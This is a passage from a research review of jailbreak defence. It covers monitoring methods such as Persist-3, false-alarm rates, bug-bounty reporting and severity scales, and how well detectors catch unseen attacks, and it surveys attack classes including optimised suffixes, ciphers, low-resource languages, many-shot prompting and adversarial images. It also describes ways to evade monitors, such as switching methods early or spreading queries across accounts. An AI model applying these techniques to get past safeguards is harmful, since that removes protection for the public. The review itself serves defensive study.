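Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the user had received the answer. Their benchmark used an automated judge for this and did not measure how long detection would take. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its method, Persist-3, monitors a series of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known source (one attack method applied to one model) explains them.

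Persist-3 reads the internal activations that each prompt causes and measures how far they lie from those typical of each known source. It then turns the distance into a p-value:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1}$$

Here $S_k(x)$ is the distance of prompt $x$ from source $k$, and $R_{k,1}, \ldots, R_{k,n_k}$ are the distances of $n_k$ stored prompts that came from that source. $\#$ denotes the number of stored prompts at least as far from the source as $x$. If there are 99 stored prompts and four are at least as far away, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p-value is evidence that $x$ did not come from source $k$.

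One odd prompt proves little, so the method averages the evidence over the last ten prompts:

$$C_{k,t} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(x_r)$$

It then takes the smallest of these averages, $\min_k C_{k,t}$, which is the evidence against the best-fitting known source. The alarm goes off if this minimum stays at or above a threshold $\tau$ for three consecutive steps. The three windows overlap, so the decision depends on 12 prompts.

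Suppose there are two known sources and the threshold is 2.5. Ten prompts from the first source would average about 1 against that source and perhaps 3.5 against the second. The minimum, 1, is below the threshold, so there is no alarm. Prompts from a new source might average 3.1 and 3.5. The minimum is now 3.1, and the developer gets an alarm if it stays that high for two more steps. A rule that reacted to evidence against any single source would have raised a false alarm in the first case.

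The researchers tested the method on eleven attack sources and four models, treating one source at a time as unknown. Each series contained 1,000 prompts and switched from a known source to the unknown one halfway. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of cases. A method that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%, under the same limits on false alarms. Neither raised an alarm in any of 1,835 series from a single known source. Persist-3 has the advantage that old prompts stop affecting its decision after 12 new ones, but in exchange it misses more than half of the switches, even with 500 prompts to detect each one.

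Attacks that resembled a known source were the hardest to detect. The correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98, though much of this is expected because the alarm depends on almost the same quantity. This pattern suits fast response fairly well if the guardrail already blocks attacks close to known ones, but it is a problem when a new variant is similar enough to a known attack to go undetected and still gets past the guardrail.

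The researchers then replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 to measure how much the alarms would add to two existing guardrails. After an alarm, every later prompt in the series goes to a stricter review. With Persist-3, the share of successful attacks that the system intercepted rose from 39.7% to 47.1% for one guardrail and from 30.4% to 37.4% for the other. The whole-history method added 10.0 and 9.6 percentage points. These gains assume that the review always prevents the harmful answer. Even under that assumption, at least half of the successful attacks got through.

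Detection would be harder in a real service, because attacks arrive mixed with ordinary requests. The method tests only whether prompts differ from known attacks, and a question about cooking differs from them too, so something else has to pick out the attacks first. An attacker can also switch methods before 12 prompts have arrived, or alternate new attacks with known ones, which weakened detection most in the researchers' tests.

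### False alarms at scale

If attacks are rare enough, any attack detector will produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 use a jailbreak the developer does not know about. A detector catches 80% of these and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 800 real attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, so one alarm in 126 is real. If a person takes five minutes to check an alarm, checking them all would take 8,400 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 1,000 people.

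A second automated check would help. If it kept 90% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 720 real attacks and 1,000 false alarms. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because if one classifier flags a harmless chemistry question, the other probably will too.

Fast response is easier than it appears from these numbers, because the developer needs only one example to start a repair. With 800 real attacks among the alarms, reviewers who checked a random 400 alarms would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one attack, though they would still have to recognise it as something new. But if attackers used the jailbreak only ten times a day and the detector caught eight, reviewers would need to check about 31,000 alarms for the same chance. Monitoring is therefore a good way to find jailbreaks that many people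 use, but it is likely to miss those that a careful attacker uses rarely.

The false alarm results for Persist-3 do not change this calculation. Persist-3 raised no false alarms in 1,835 independent series, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.16%. Those series also contained only attacks, so they measure how often the method mistakes a known attack for a new one rather than how often it would flag a harmless request.

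### Reports from outside researchers

Someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to alert the developer before its own monitoring detects the problem, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a reporting system that often prevents this. As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

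Some reporting programmes also slow down repairs at other companies. The bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. If a researcher finds that a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it may be unclear whether they can warn the other companies. The harm window at each of those companies then stays open until it finds the jailbreak independently. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this by letting anyone report without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected developers.

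Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists attack vectors among the information member firms may share under an agreement announced in March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this channel. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers at once and publish how long each takes to fix a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot see these times, so they cannot calculate the harm window for any real service.

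### Ranking repairs by severity

A developer that learns of several jailbreaks at once has to decide which to fix first. According to Ferreira, the severity score that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four in the draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026.

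Anthropic's first criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops and the jailbreak receives the lowest rating. The second is breadth, or how many different tasks the technique works on. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites the "Do Anything Now" prompt, from the first months of ChatGPT, as an early example of a very broad jailbreak. People could add it to almost any request. The other two criteria are how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack and how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

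The total of the four scores places a jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Reviewers can raise this rating but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

A jailbreak's severity rating can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, and rates it serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer with a long list of repairs would therefore need to regrade them from time to time.

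Severity alone does not give the best order for repairs. Anthropic describes each band as several times more serious than the last. Suppose the factor is five, so that if one use of a CJS-1 jailbreak does one unit of harm, one use of a CJS-4 jailbreak does 125. Suppose also that attackers use the severe jailbreak four times a day and the mild one 300 times, causing 500 and 300 units of harm a day. One team can repair the severe one in ten days or the mild one in a single day. Starting with the severe one allows 500 × 10 + 300 × 11 = 8,300 units of harm in total. Starting with the mild one reduces this to 300 × 1 + 500 × 11 = 5,800, so the quick repair should come first.

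Anthropic's scale also includes how easily attackers can obtain a technique, which partly determines how many use it. Multiplying the rating by the number of uses, as in this example, counts that factor twice. A developer calculating harm this way would do better to leave ease of access out of the rating and estimate use from observed traffic where it has any.

The calculation also treats harm as additive, which few people would accept for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A developer can act against those before the repair is ready. Anthropic can widen its "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The most drastic option is to withdraw the model. The US government had access to Fable 5 shut down within days of its launch over a reported jailbreak. This closed the harm window at once but also cut off every legitimate user.

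A shared scale would make such decisions easier to compare. Kahn reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as those that led to export controls on Fable, a judgement that is hard to check without agreed criteria. But someone still has to apply the criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate their severity, since they like to advertise how well their safeguards withstand outside testing.

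### Misuse that a repair comes too late to stop

Peng and colleagues accept that fast response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can directly cause great damage. If each harmful answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the 560 answers in the first example would carry a risk of about 5.4%, and the 240 answers in the shorter harm window about 2.4%. Noticing the jailbreak sooner would more than halve the risk, but a developer could reasonably find 2.4% unacceptable for one jailbreak.

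Fast response works better when an attacker needs the model's help over a long period, because a repair can interrupt the project. It also works better when people first try a new jailbreak on trivial requests, which warns the developer before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Neither condition is guaranteed. An attacker who has planned the questions in advance could ask them all in an afternoon and do the rest of the work without the model.

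Private attacks are a more basic difficulty because a developer cannot respond to a jailbreak it never sees. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. An attacker with a different method has good reason to keep it secret, or to sell it to someone who will.

Noticing a private attack, like attack-agnostic defence, depends on recognising harmful answers, but fast response allows more time for this. A guardrail has to check an answer while the user waits, whereas a slower model or a human expert can examine it the next day. An answer in disguised language might get past the guardrail but still look suspicious to a reviewer who can see the whole conversation. If an attacker splits the task across many harmless-looking conversations, the extra time helps only if the reviewer can connect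 them.

Fast response is weakest for models with public weights. A company that hosts a model can change its guardrail for every user at once, but it cannot recall or update copies that people have downloaded. Anyone who runs a copy can ignore the repair or remove the guardrail, so for them the harm window never closes. A later release may not close it for new users either. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without modification.

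## How well detectors trained on earlier attacks catch later ones

A developer who adds each new jailbreak to a guardrail's training data needs to know how many later jailbreaks the updated guardrail will also stop. If it stops only those already reported, the developer has to repeat the process for each new one. Researchers measure this by training a detector, a guardrail that labels inputs as attacks or harmless, on some attacks and testing it on others. In published tests, detectors have caught from 10% to almost 100% of the attacks that weren't in their training data. Much of that range comes from the choice of test attacks.

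### Why a random split flatters a detector

The usual way to test a detector is to collect attacks and harmless prompts, set aside a random fifth for testing and train on the rest. This works badly for jailbreaks because when someone finds a prompt that works, others reuse it with their own requests. Suppose a collection contains ten copies of one jailbreak, each with a different request, and one copy lands in the test set. The chance that the other nine land there too is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. The detector will almost certainly have trained on the same jailbreak, so it can score well by memorising the wording.

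The prompts in a test set can also make the same request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read internal activations, points out that one public set of suffix attacks repeats one underlying request and varies mainly in the suffix. A detector could recognise every prompt from the request alone. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

Detectors can also learn to recognize the source of the data instead of the attacks. If the jailbreaks come from a forum and the harmless prompts from a set of school exercises, a detector may learn to tell forum posts from exercises. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites research that found many such shortcuts. In that research, standard splits overstated the area under the curve by several points compared with tests on a dataset left out of training. The area under the curve is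 the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input.

A dated test keeps the real order of events, so it shows how well a detector trained on a given day would have caught later attacks. But it counts later uses of old jailbreaks, which can make the detector look better at catching new ones than it is. A held-out family test leaves whole families of jailbreaks out of training and tests the detector on those, but the result depends on where the researchers draw the line between families. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on AI agents, treats the score from random splits as a ceiling and the score on held-out families as the one relevant to deployment.

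Neither kind of test includes an attacker who studies the detector. According to *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), tests on a changed mix of attacks and tests with adaptive attacks, like those of Nasr and colleagues, are complementary checks before deployment.

### Ten months of jailbreaks from 2023

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on dated jailbreaks from February to December 2023. Most of the attacks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The team collected 76 distinct jailbreaks from 188 snapshots of the site saved by the Internet Archive. Outsiders cannot see how often people used each jailbreak, so the team estimated this from the votes and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes so far, to imitate novices who pick something well known. The rest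 favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends.

This produced 3,000 samples. The team added about 900 jailbreaks from an existing collection of forum and chat-group prompts, whose labels it corrected by hand. Almost every jailbreak received its own harmful request, so a detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

The 19,650 harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. While checking them, the team found and relabelled 54 jailbreaks. Without the relabelling, a perfect detector would have appeared to have a false positive rate of about 0.27%, well above the team's strictest limit of 0.1%. Under that limit, a detector can flag only about 20 of the harmless prompts, so a few wrong labels can change the result.

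The detector is a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts before the main model answers them. Piet and colleagues compared a version trained only on the first month of data with two versions retrained every week. One used correct human labels throughout. The other used human labels for the first month, and after that each new version trained on the labels the previous version had assigned to new prompts.

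| Training | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed detector missed 42 in every 1,000 jailbreaks and the retrained versions missed 3. The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to older ones for the previous week's version to detect them. Training on these new jailbreaks then allowed the next version to detect ones that differed a little more from the originals.

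Retraining a detector on its own labels works well only if it starts with enough human labels and is retrained often. When the team began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, at a 0.3% false positive rate. Retraining weekly on its own labels raised this to 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for human labels. Retraining monthly on its own labels gave 95.6%, almost the same as no retraining. Another detector needed less compute because the team trained only a final classification layer. It did slightly worse after retraining on its own labels than with no retraining, even when it began with a full month of human labels.

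The fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, which is evidence that the jailbreaks changed. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they changed. The collection contains about 390 jailbreak samples a month, so a miss rate of 5.5% means about 21 prompts. Since most samples come from only 76 jailbreaks, one popular new jailbreak could account for all 21.

Many of the attacks behind the 99.7% figure were also not new. The website data supplied 70 samples a week but averaged fewer than two new jailbreaks a week, so most of the later samples probably combined new requests with jailbreaks that the detector had already trained on. The team also dated each jailbreak from the day it gained the most votes. This leaves out the start of the harm window, when only the inventor and a few others used the jailbreak. A developer would learn more from a score that counted each distinct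 jailbreak once, at its first use.

Piet and colleagues limited the collection to handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that worked for many requests. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. Attacks changed slowly in 2023, but they may change faster now because researchers have since automated much of the search for jailbreaks.

### Two families outside the training data

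Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on two attack families missing from the collection. GCG produces optimised suffixes, while AutoDAN produces readable text using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates. The team generated 24 GCG attacks and 32 AutoDAN attacks and combined each with 50 harmful requests. They obtained harmful answers to 74% of the GCG prompts and 77% of the AutoDAN prompts.

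The detector caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Retraining it on its own labels would probably have made this worse, because it would have labelled about nine in ten of these attacks as harmless.

To find such attacks, the team built a monitor that tests a prompt's effects instead of its wording, a method it calls active monitoring. The monitor starts with conversations in which a moderation program has flagged the model's answer as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request. The monitor then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral 7B, a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

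Counting kinds of harm, rather than harmful answers, helps to distinguish universal jailbreaks from other harmful prompts. A long story written to obtain one violent scene may produce that scene for all ten new requests because the model ignores them, but the monitor would count only one kind of harm. The count would be zero if the model refused all ten requests, and could reach ten for a jailbreak that worked for everything.

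The monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. In the AutoDAN test, 1,232 of the 1,600 prompts drew harmful answers. The detector caught about 123 of these and the monitor about 628, so roughly 600 successful attacks got past the monitor. Piet and colleagues say the monitor missed attacks because the step that separates the jailbreak from the request can fail when part of a prompt is nonsense. A better separation method might therefore catch more.

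On the handwritten jailbreaks from 2023, the monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector. It caught 95.9% of the successful ones at a 1% false positive rate, whereas the detector caught 99.8% of all attempts. But the monitor also caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the monitor to find new types of jailbreak and add examples of them to the detector's training data. The monitor would then supply the first example that fast response needs.

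Like other attack-agnostic defences, active monitoring can miss a disguised harmful answer. The monitor also tests only for universal jailbreaks, so it will usually miss a prompt written for one request. And since it runs the suspected jailbreak on Mistral, it could miss one that works only on the developer's own model.

### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, obtained much better results on types of jailbreak that they had left out of training. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to recognise jailbreaks in English. When they split the data randomly into training and test sets, it caught an average of 98.3% of jailbreaks over 30 runs. They then removed one type at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that type.

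| Type left out | Broader group | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 96% |
| Acting as a superior model | Privilege escalation | 100% |
| Claiming administrator access | Privilege escalation | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | Privilege escalation | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Its own group | 92% |

The detector did better on two of the held-out types than it did on jailbreaks overall when the data was split at random. Leaving out those types evidently removed little useful information from the training data. When the team left out one of the three privilege-escalation types, the other two stayed in the training data. Performance dropped most on ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the most distinct type.

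Some examples of a held-out type may also have stayed in the training data. People had labelled only some of the jailbreaks by type, so the team trained classifiers to label the rest. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate, but many labels could still be wrong. A jailbreak could also belong to several types.

The jailbreak types also share vocabulary. Frequent keywords included "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines", and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that discussion of the developer's rules may itself be a sign of a jailbreak. A detector that relies on this sign can recognise a new type that mentions the same rules, but an attacker could avoid mentioning them. The study also excluded other languages and apparently random strings, for which these words would have been less useful.

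The results may look better partly because of a higher false positive rate. The team kept the source data's ratio of about nine harmless prompts to each jailbreak in the test. At that ratio, the reported 99% accuracy on role play would allow a false positive rate of about 1%, ten times the strictest rate in *JailbreaksOverTime*.

### A shared pattern across attack families

A detector of prompt-leakage attacks, in which the attacker tries to extract the hidden instructions an operator has given a model, did even better on held-out families. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, trained their detector on three attack families and tested it on a fourth, repeating this for each family. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average. It produced no false positives in these tests, but its false positive rate reached 3.4% when the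 team mixed attacks into other kinds of traffic.

The part of the detector that produced this result links each question in a session to the most similar earlier question, if the two are similar enough. A small neural network then classifies the group of linked questions by the strength and arrangement of the links, not directly by the wording. Attacks in all four families search for the hidden instructions by asking many related questions, so they leave similar patterns even when their wording differs. When one family is left out of training, the detector still learns the pattern from the other three.

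This part of the detector needs a group of at least 30 questions to find a pattern, so an attack that works within a few attempts can succeed before the group is large enough. A separate classifier checks individual questions in the meantime, but on its own it caught only 69% of attacks in one set of tests. Nayan and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might spread the questions across several accounts.

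They suggest that the method might extend to detecting people who are searching for a jailbreak, since the search often involves repeated attempts. It would be much less useful against people who later copy the finished prompt and use it once.

### Finished guardrails against different families

Tests of finished guardrails also show large differences between attack families. Wang and colleagues tested several guardrails on nine published attacks, with Llama 3 8B as the main model. The table gives the share of attack prompts that got past each of three guardrails when it screened only the input. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta. WildGuard and GuardReasoner use larger language models, and GuardReasoner also generates step-by-step reasoning before classifying a prompt.

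| Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GCG suffixes | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 94% | 6% | 7% |
| Division of the request into parts | 94% | 50% | 36% |
| Requests in Bengali | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| Multi-turn attack (ActorAttack) | Over 99% | 76% | 74% |

Many of the prompts that got past the guardrails would still have failed to get harmful help from the model. Even without a guardrail, Llama 3 gave harmful help for only 4.4% of the Bengali requests. The pass rates are therefore better evidence of how well the guardrails detect attacks than of how dangerous each attack is.

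Wang and colleagues did not control what the guardrails had trained on, so this was not a test on held-out attack families. Prompt Guard may have stopped every handwritten jailbreak because its training data contained many of the same public prompts. Its detection rate also depends on the threshold. When Piet and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on their own data, Prompt Guard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, most of which were handwritten. A later version's detection rate varied just as much in the prompt-leakage tests, where it caught about 96% of the questions from one attack family and 35% from another.

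In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard model let through 3% of attacks from a genetic search but 19% from an attacking language model. Out of 300 attempts with each attack, 55 succeeded only with the language model, six only with the genetic search and three with both. The paper's explanation is that the genetic search put fluent framing sentences around the request, and the guard model usually recognised the result as a jailbreak attempt. The attacking language model, by contrast, rewrote the request itself until it looked harmless.

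The detection rates of simpler filters can vary even more between attacks. In the same study, a perplexity filter blocked every prompt with an optimised suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. Neither result tests detection of a held-out attack family, since the researchers did not vary the training data.

### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers had already found the same problem in image classifiers. Most defences at the time protected only against small changes in pixel values, as measured by a few standard formulas. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a wider test that included four new attacks. Existing defences gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on, and the standard tests had not revealed this.

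*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) responded by training against a broader set of changes. It aimed to cover every change to an image that would fool the classifier but that a person would not notice. Since people could not judge every possible image, the researchers used LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network represents two images. A small distance usually means that the images look alike to a person. The researchers found that this training also protected classifiers against kinds of attack that it had not included.

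In adversarial training terms, the method enlarges $S$, the set of changes used in training, so that it covers more of $T$, the set available to the attacker. The later attacks are unforeseen in that nobody has listed them, but many still fall inside $S$ because a person would not notice the changes they make. Latent adversarial training later applied a related idea to language models.

The perceptual method assumes that an attacker must keep the image looking almost the same for the change to go unnoticed. Jailbreaks have no such restriction, because a user of a chat model can write anything. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* suggests extending the method to text and audio. To cover jailbreaks, the method would need a new measure of distance that places two prompts close together whenever they seek the same harmful help. Building that measure is nearly the same problem as building a guardrail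 that recognises every harmful request.

### The results by grade of novelty

The table sorts the results into the four grades of novelty, which depend on what the defender knew and had examples of. An attack family that other researchers know well can still be new to a detector if the detector's training data contained no examples of it. Some of the boundaries between grades are debatable.

| Grade | Attacks in the test | Result |
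|---|---|---|
| Repeats and grade 1, perhaps some grade 2 | Later handwritten jailbreaks from 2023 | 95.8% caught without retraining, 99.7% with weekly retraining |
| 2 | Held-out types of privilege escalation | 96% to 100% caught |
| 2 | Held-out families of prompt leakage | 99.98% caught |
| Probably 1 or 2 | Rewritten requests against a fixed guard model | 81% of attempts failed |
| 3 | Held-out role play and ethical appeals | 96% and 92% caught |
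| 3 | GCG and AutoDAN against the retrained detector | 14% and 10% caught |
| 3 | GCG and AutoDAN against the monitor | 79% and 51% caught |
| 3, by analogy | Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers | Little protection from most defences, more from perceptual training |
| Unclear | Nine published attacks on finished guardrails | Almost none to all blocked, depending on the attack and guardrail |

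Detectors have mostly done well up to grade 2, as in Peng and colleagues' test of rapid response, but results for grade 3 vary widely. Ethical appeals and role play are different families, but people write both in ordinary prose and often mention the same rules in them. GCG and AutoDAN produce text that has less in common with handwritten jailbreaks. A new attack's similarity to the training examples therefore seems to matter more than whether a catalogue puts them in different families.

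That similarity depends on what the detector measures. A GCG suffix and a role-play prompt are very different inputs to a text classifier, but both can make a model produce many kinds of harm, which is the property the monitor measures. The prompt-leakage families also differ in wording but share a pattern of repeated questions. A developer can make a detector work on more families by choosing a signal they share, but it will still miss attacks without that signal.

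No result in the table clearly belongs in grade 4. GCG and AutoDAN were absent from the detector's training data, but researchers had been using automated search to attack classifiers for years. To simulate a new weakness more closely, researchers could remove from the training data every attack family that exploits the same weakness, for example ciphers, rare languages and pictures of text, and then test the detector on all of them. They would first have to establish which families share a weakness, and existing accounts of the causes do not always agree.

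## Which attack classes could have been foreseen

Held-out family tests imitate a new attack by hiding an old one from the detector. Several attack classes since 2023 were actually new to defenders. The published record shows what researchers knew when each one appeared, and therefore whether a careful reader could have predicted it.

### What counts as a prediction

Almost any attack looks predictable once it has happened, because someone can search older papers for a passage that fits it. Three labels help separate such fits from real predictions. A forecast means someone wrote, before the first public report, that the attack would work. An implication means an earlier account described the weakness precisely enough to suggest a test, but apparently nobody drew the conclusion in print. A later fit means people made the connection only after the attack. The labels are editorial judgements,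 and a reader could reasonably dispute several.

### Optimised suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) presented the first reliable search for suffixes that jailbreak safety-trained chat models. The search was run on small models with public weights, but the suffixes it found also worked on commercial models, for up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

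*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) had used the same idea four years earlier. The method used a model's gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the output, to find short strings that cause a chosen error when attached to almost any input. One string made the text generator GPT-2 produce racist text even when the rest of the prompt was harmless, and it also worked on a larger version of the model. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the result did not show that the method could overcome a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

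In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) conjectured that a better text search might make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. The best existing searches succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training. Either the model was robust or the searches were weak. To find out which, the researchers used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2 in which a successful input was certain to exist. The best search they tested solved 11.1% of these cases, and only 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens, so its low success rate against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

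The conjecture came true about a month later. It is the clearest forecast among these cases because it named the type of attack and gave reasons to expect success. However, Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the paper that confirmed it, and they may already have had promising results when they made the conjecture.

This attack required no new ability in the models, and Zou and colleagues say its parts already existed in very similar forms. At each step, an older program picked one position in the string and looked for a better token there, while theirs considered every position. In one test, the older program got the model to produce the exact target text in 25% of cases, and the new one did so in 88%.

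### Encodings and rare languages

Wei and colleagues proposed in July 2023 that safety training generalises less widely than ability. This explains encoded jailbreaks well but did not predict the first of them, since their paper cites a public post from earlier that year about talking to GPT-4 in Morse code. A month after their paper, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) reported that the most effective English cipher got past GPT-4's safety training 72.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo's only 23.7%. Wei and colleagues had also found the more capable model more vulnerable in their own tests.

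The explanation was more useful for predicting attacks that use other languages. Wei and colleagues had listed translation among the disguises that a model may understand without refusing, and had advised caution about how far safety training carries over. In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages for *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They sorted the languages into three groups of four by how much text exists in each. In the group with the least text, 79% of requests worked in at least one of the four languages. The figure was 22% for the middle group and 11% for the group with the most text. The untranslated English requests worked less than 1% of the time.

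Rarer languages did not always work better for attackers. Attacks in Zulu succeeded on 53% of requests but attacks in Guarani on only 16%, largely because about two-thirds of GPT-4's responses to Guarani were unclear. Nobody could have picked out Zulu from the theory alone, since outsiders did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they showed how the attack works but did not explain why.

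Yong and colleagues also repeated an attack that used a common encoding and had worked on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests. Against a newer version of GPT-4, it worked on one request in 520. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard. If so, OpenAI had fixed one weakness of this kind while a closely related one remained.

### Many examples in a long context

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (April 2024) was the first public report that hundreds of invented exchanges in one prompt could override safety training. The number of tokens a model could process at once had grown from about 4,000 at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models by the time of the report.

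In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that prompts with five examples never jailbroke Claude 2.0, but prompts with 256 did so consistently. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 270 per example, so a 4,000-token context window would have held only about 15 examples.

Two earlier papers pointed towards the attack. Wolf and colleagues' theorem of April 2023 gave developers a reason to test long prompts. In October 2023, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of attack with only a few examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues are a different group from the one that wrote *Jailbroken*.

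A developer could even have estimated how long the prompts would need to be. Anil and colleagues found that adding examples helps the attacker according to a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P_n] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$P_n$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after $n$ examples. $C$ reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, $\alpha$ is how quickly extra examples make it more likely, and $K$ is the value that the left side approaches as $n$ grows.

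Suppose that $C$ is 16, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero. The left side is then 8 with four examples, 4 with 16 and 1 with 256, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.03%, 2% and 37%. A developer who measured the first two probabilities on short prompts could have predicted the third. These measurements were possible in 2023, because the probability rises steadily long before the attack usually succeeds. But Anil and colleagues published this law together with the attack, so it is not a forecast that anyone made, though it shows what developers could have done.

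The same formula explains why further training was a weak defence. Standard safety training reduced the initial chance of a harmful answer but did not reduce $\alpha$. In the example, if training doubled $C$, the attacker would need four times as many examples, which would fit in a longer context window. Training the model specifically against the attack also failed once the attack was long enough. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case reducing the success rate from 61% to 2%.

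Anthropic concluded that even harmless-looking improvements can have "unforeseen consequences". A defender who waited for a thorough study of the new ability would have been late, because *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), from Google DeepMind, came out two weeks after the attack. That paper reported large gains on ordinary tasks from hundreds or thousands of examples.

### Images, audio and visible reasoning

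Image attacks were the easiest to foresee. Researchers had been making adversarial images for a decade when developers began to let chat models read pictures. Before the public could use image input in GPT-4, Carlini and colleagues used a standard attack program from that work to make models begin their replies with toxic words. It succeeded every time on all the open models they tried. A month later, *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) described attack images that someone could make with access only to the part of the model that processes pictures. It concluded that safety training has to cover every kind of input, not just text.

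Carlini and colleagues also expected future inputs such as audio to bring new vulnerabilities. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, June 2025) cites studies of audio jailbreaks that simulate emotion. The forecast was right about the input but did not include this method, which resembles persuasion more than it does adversarial images.

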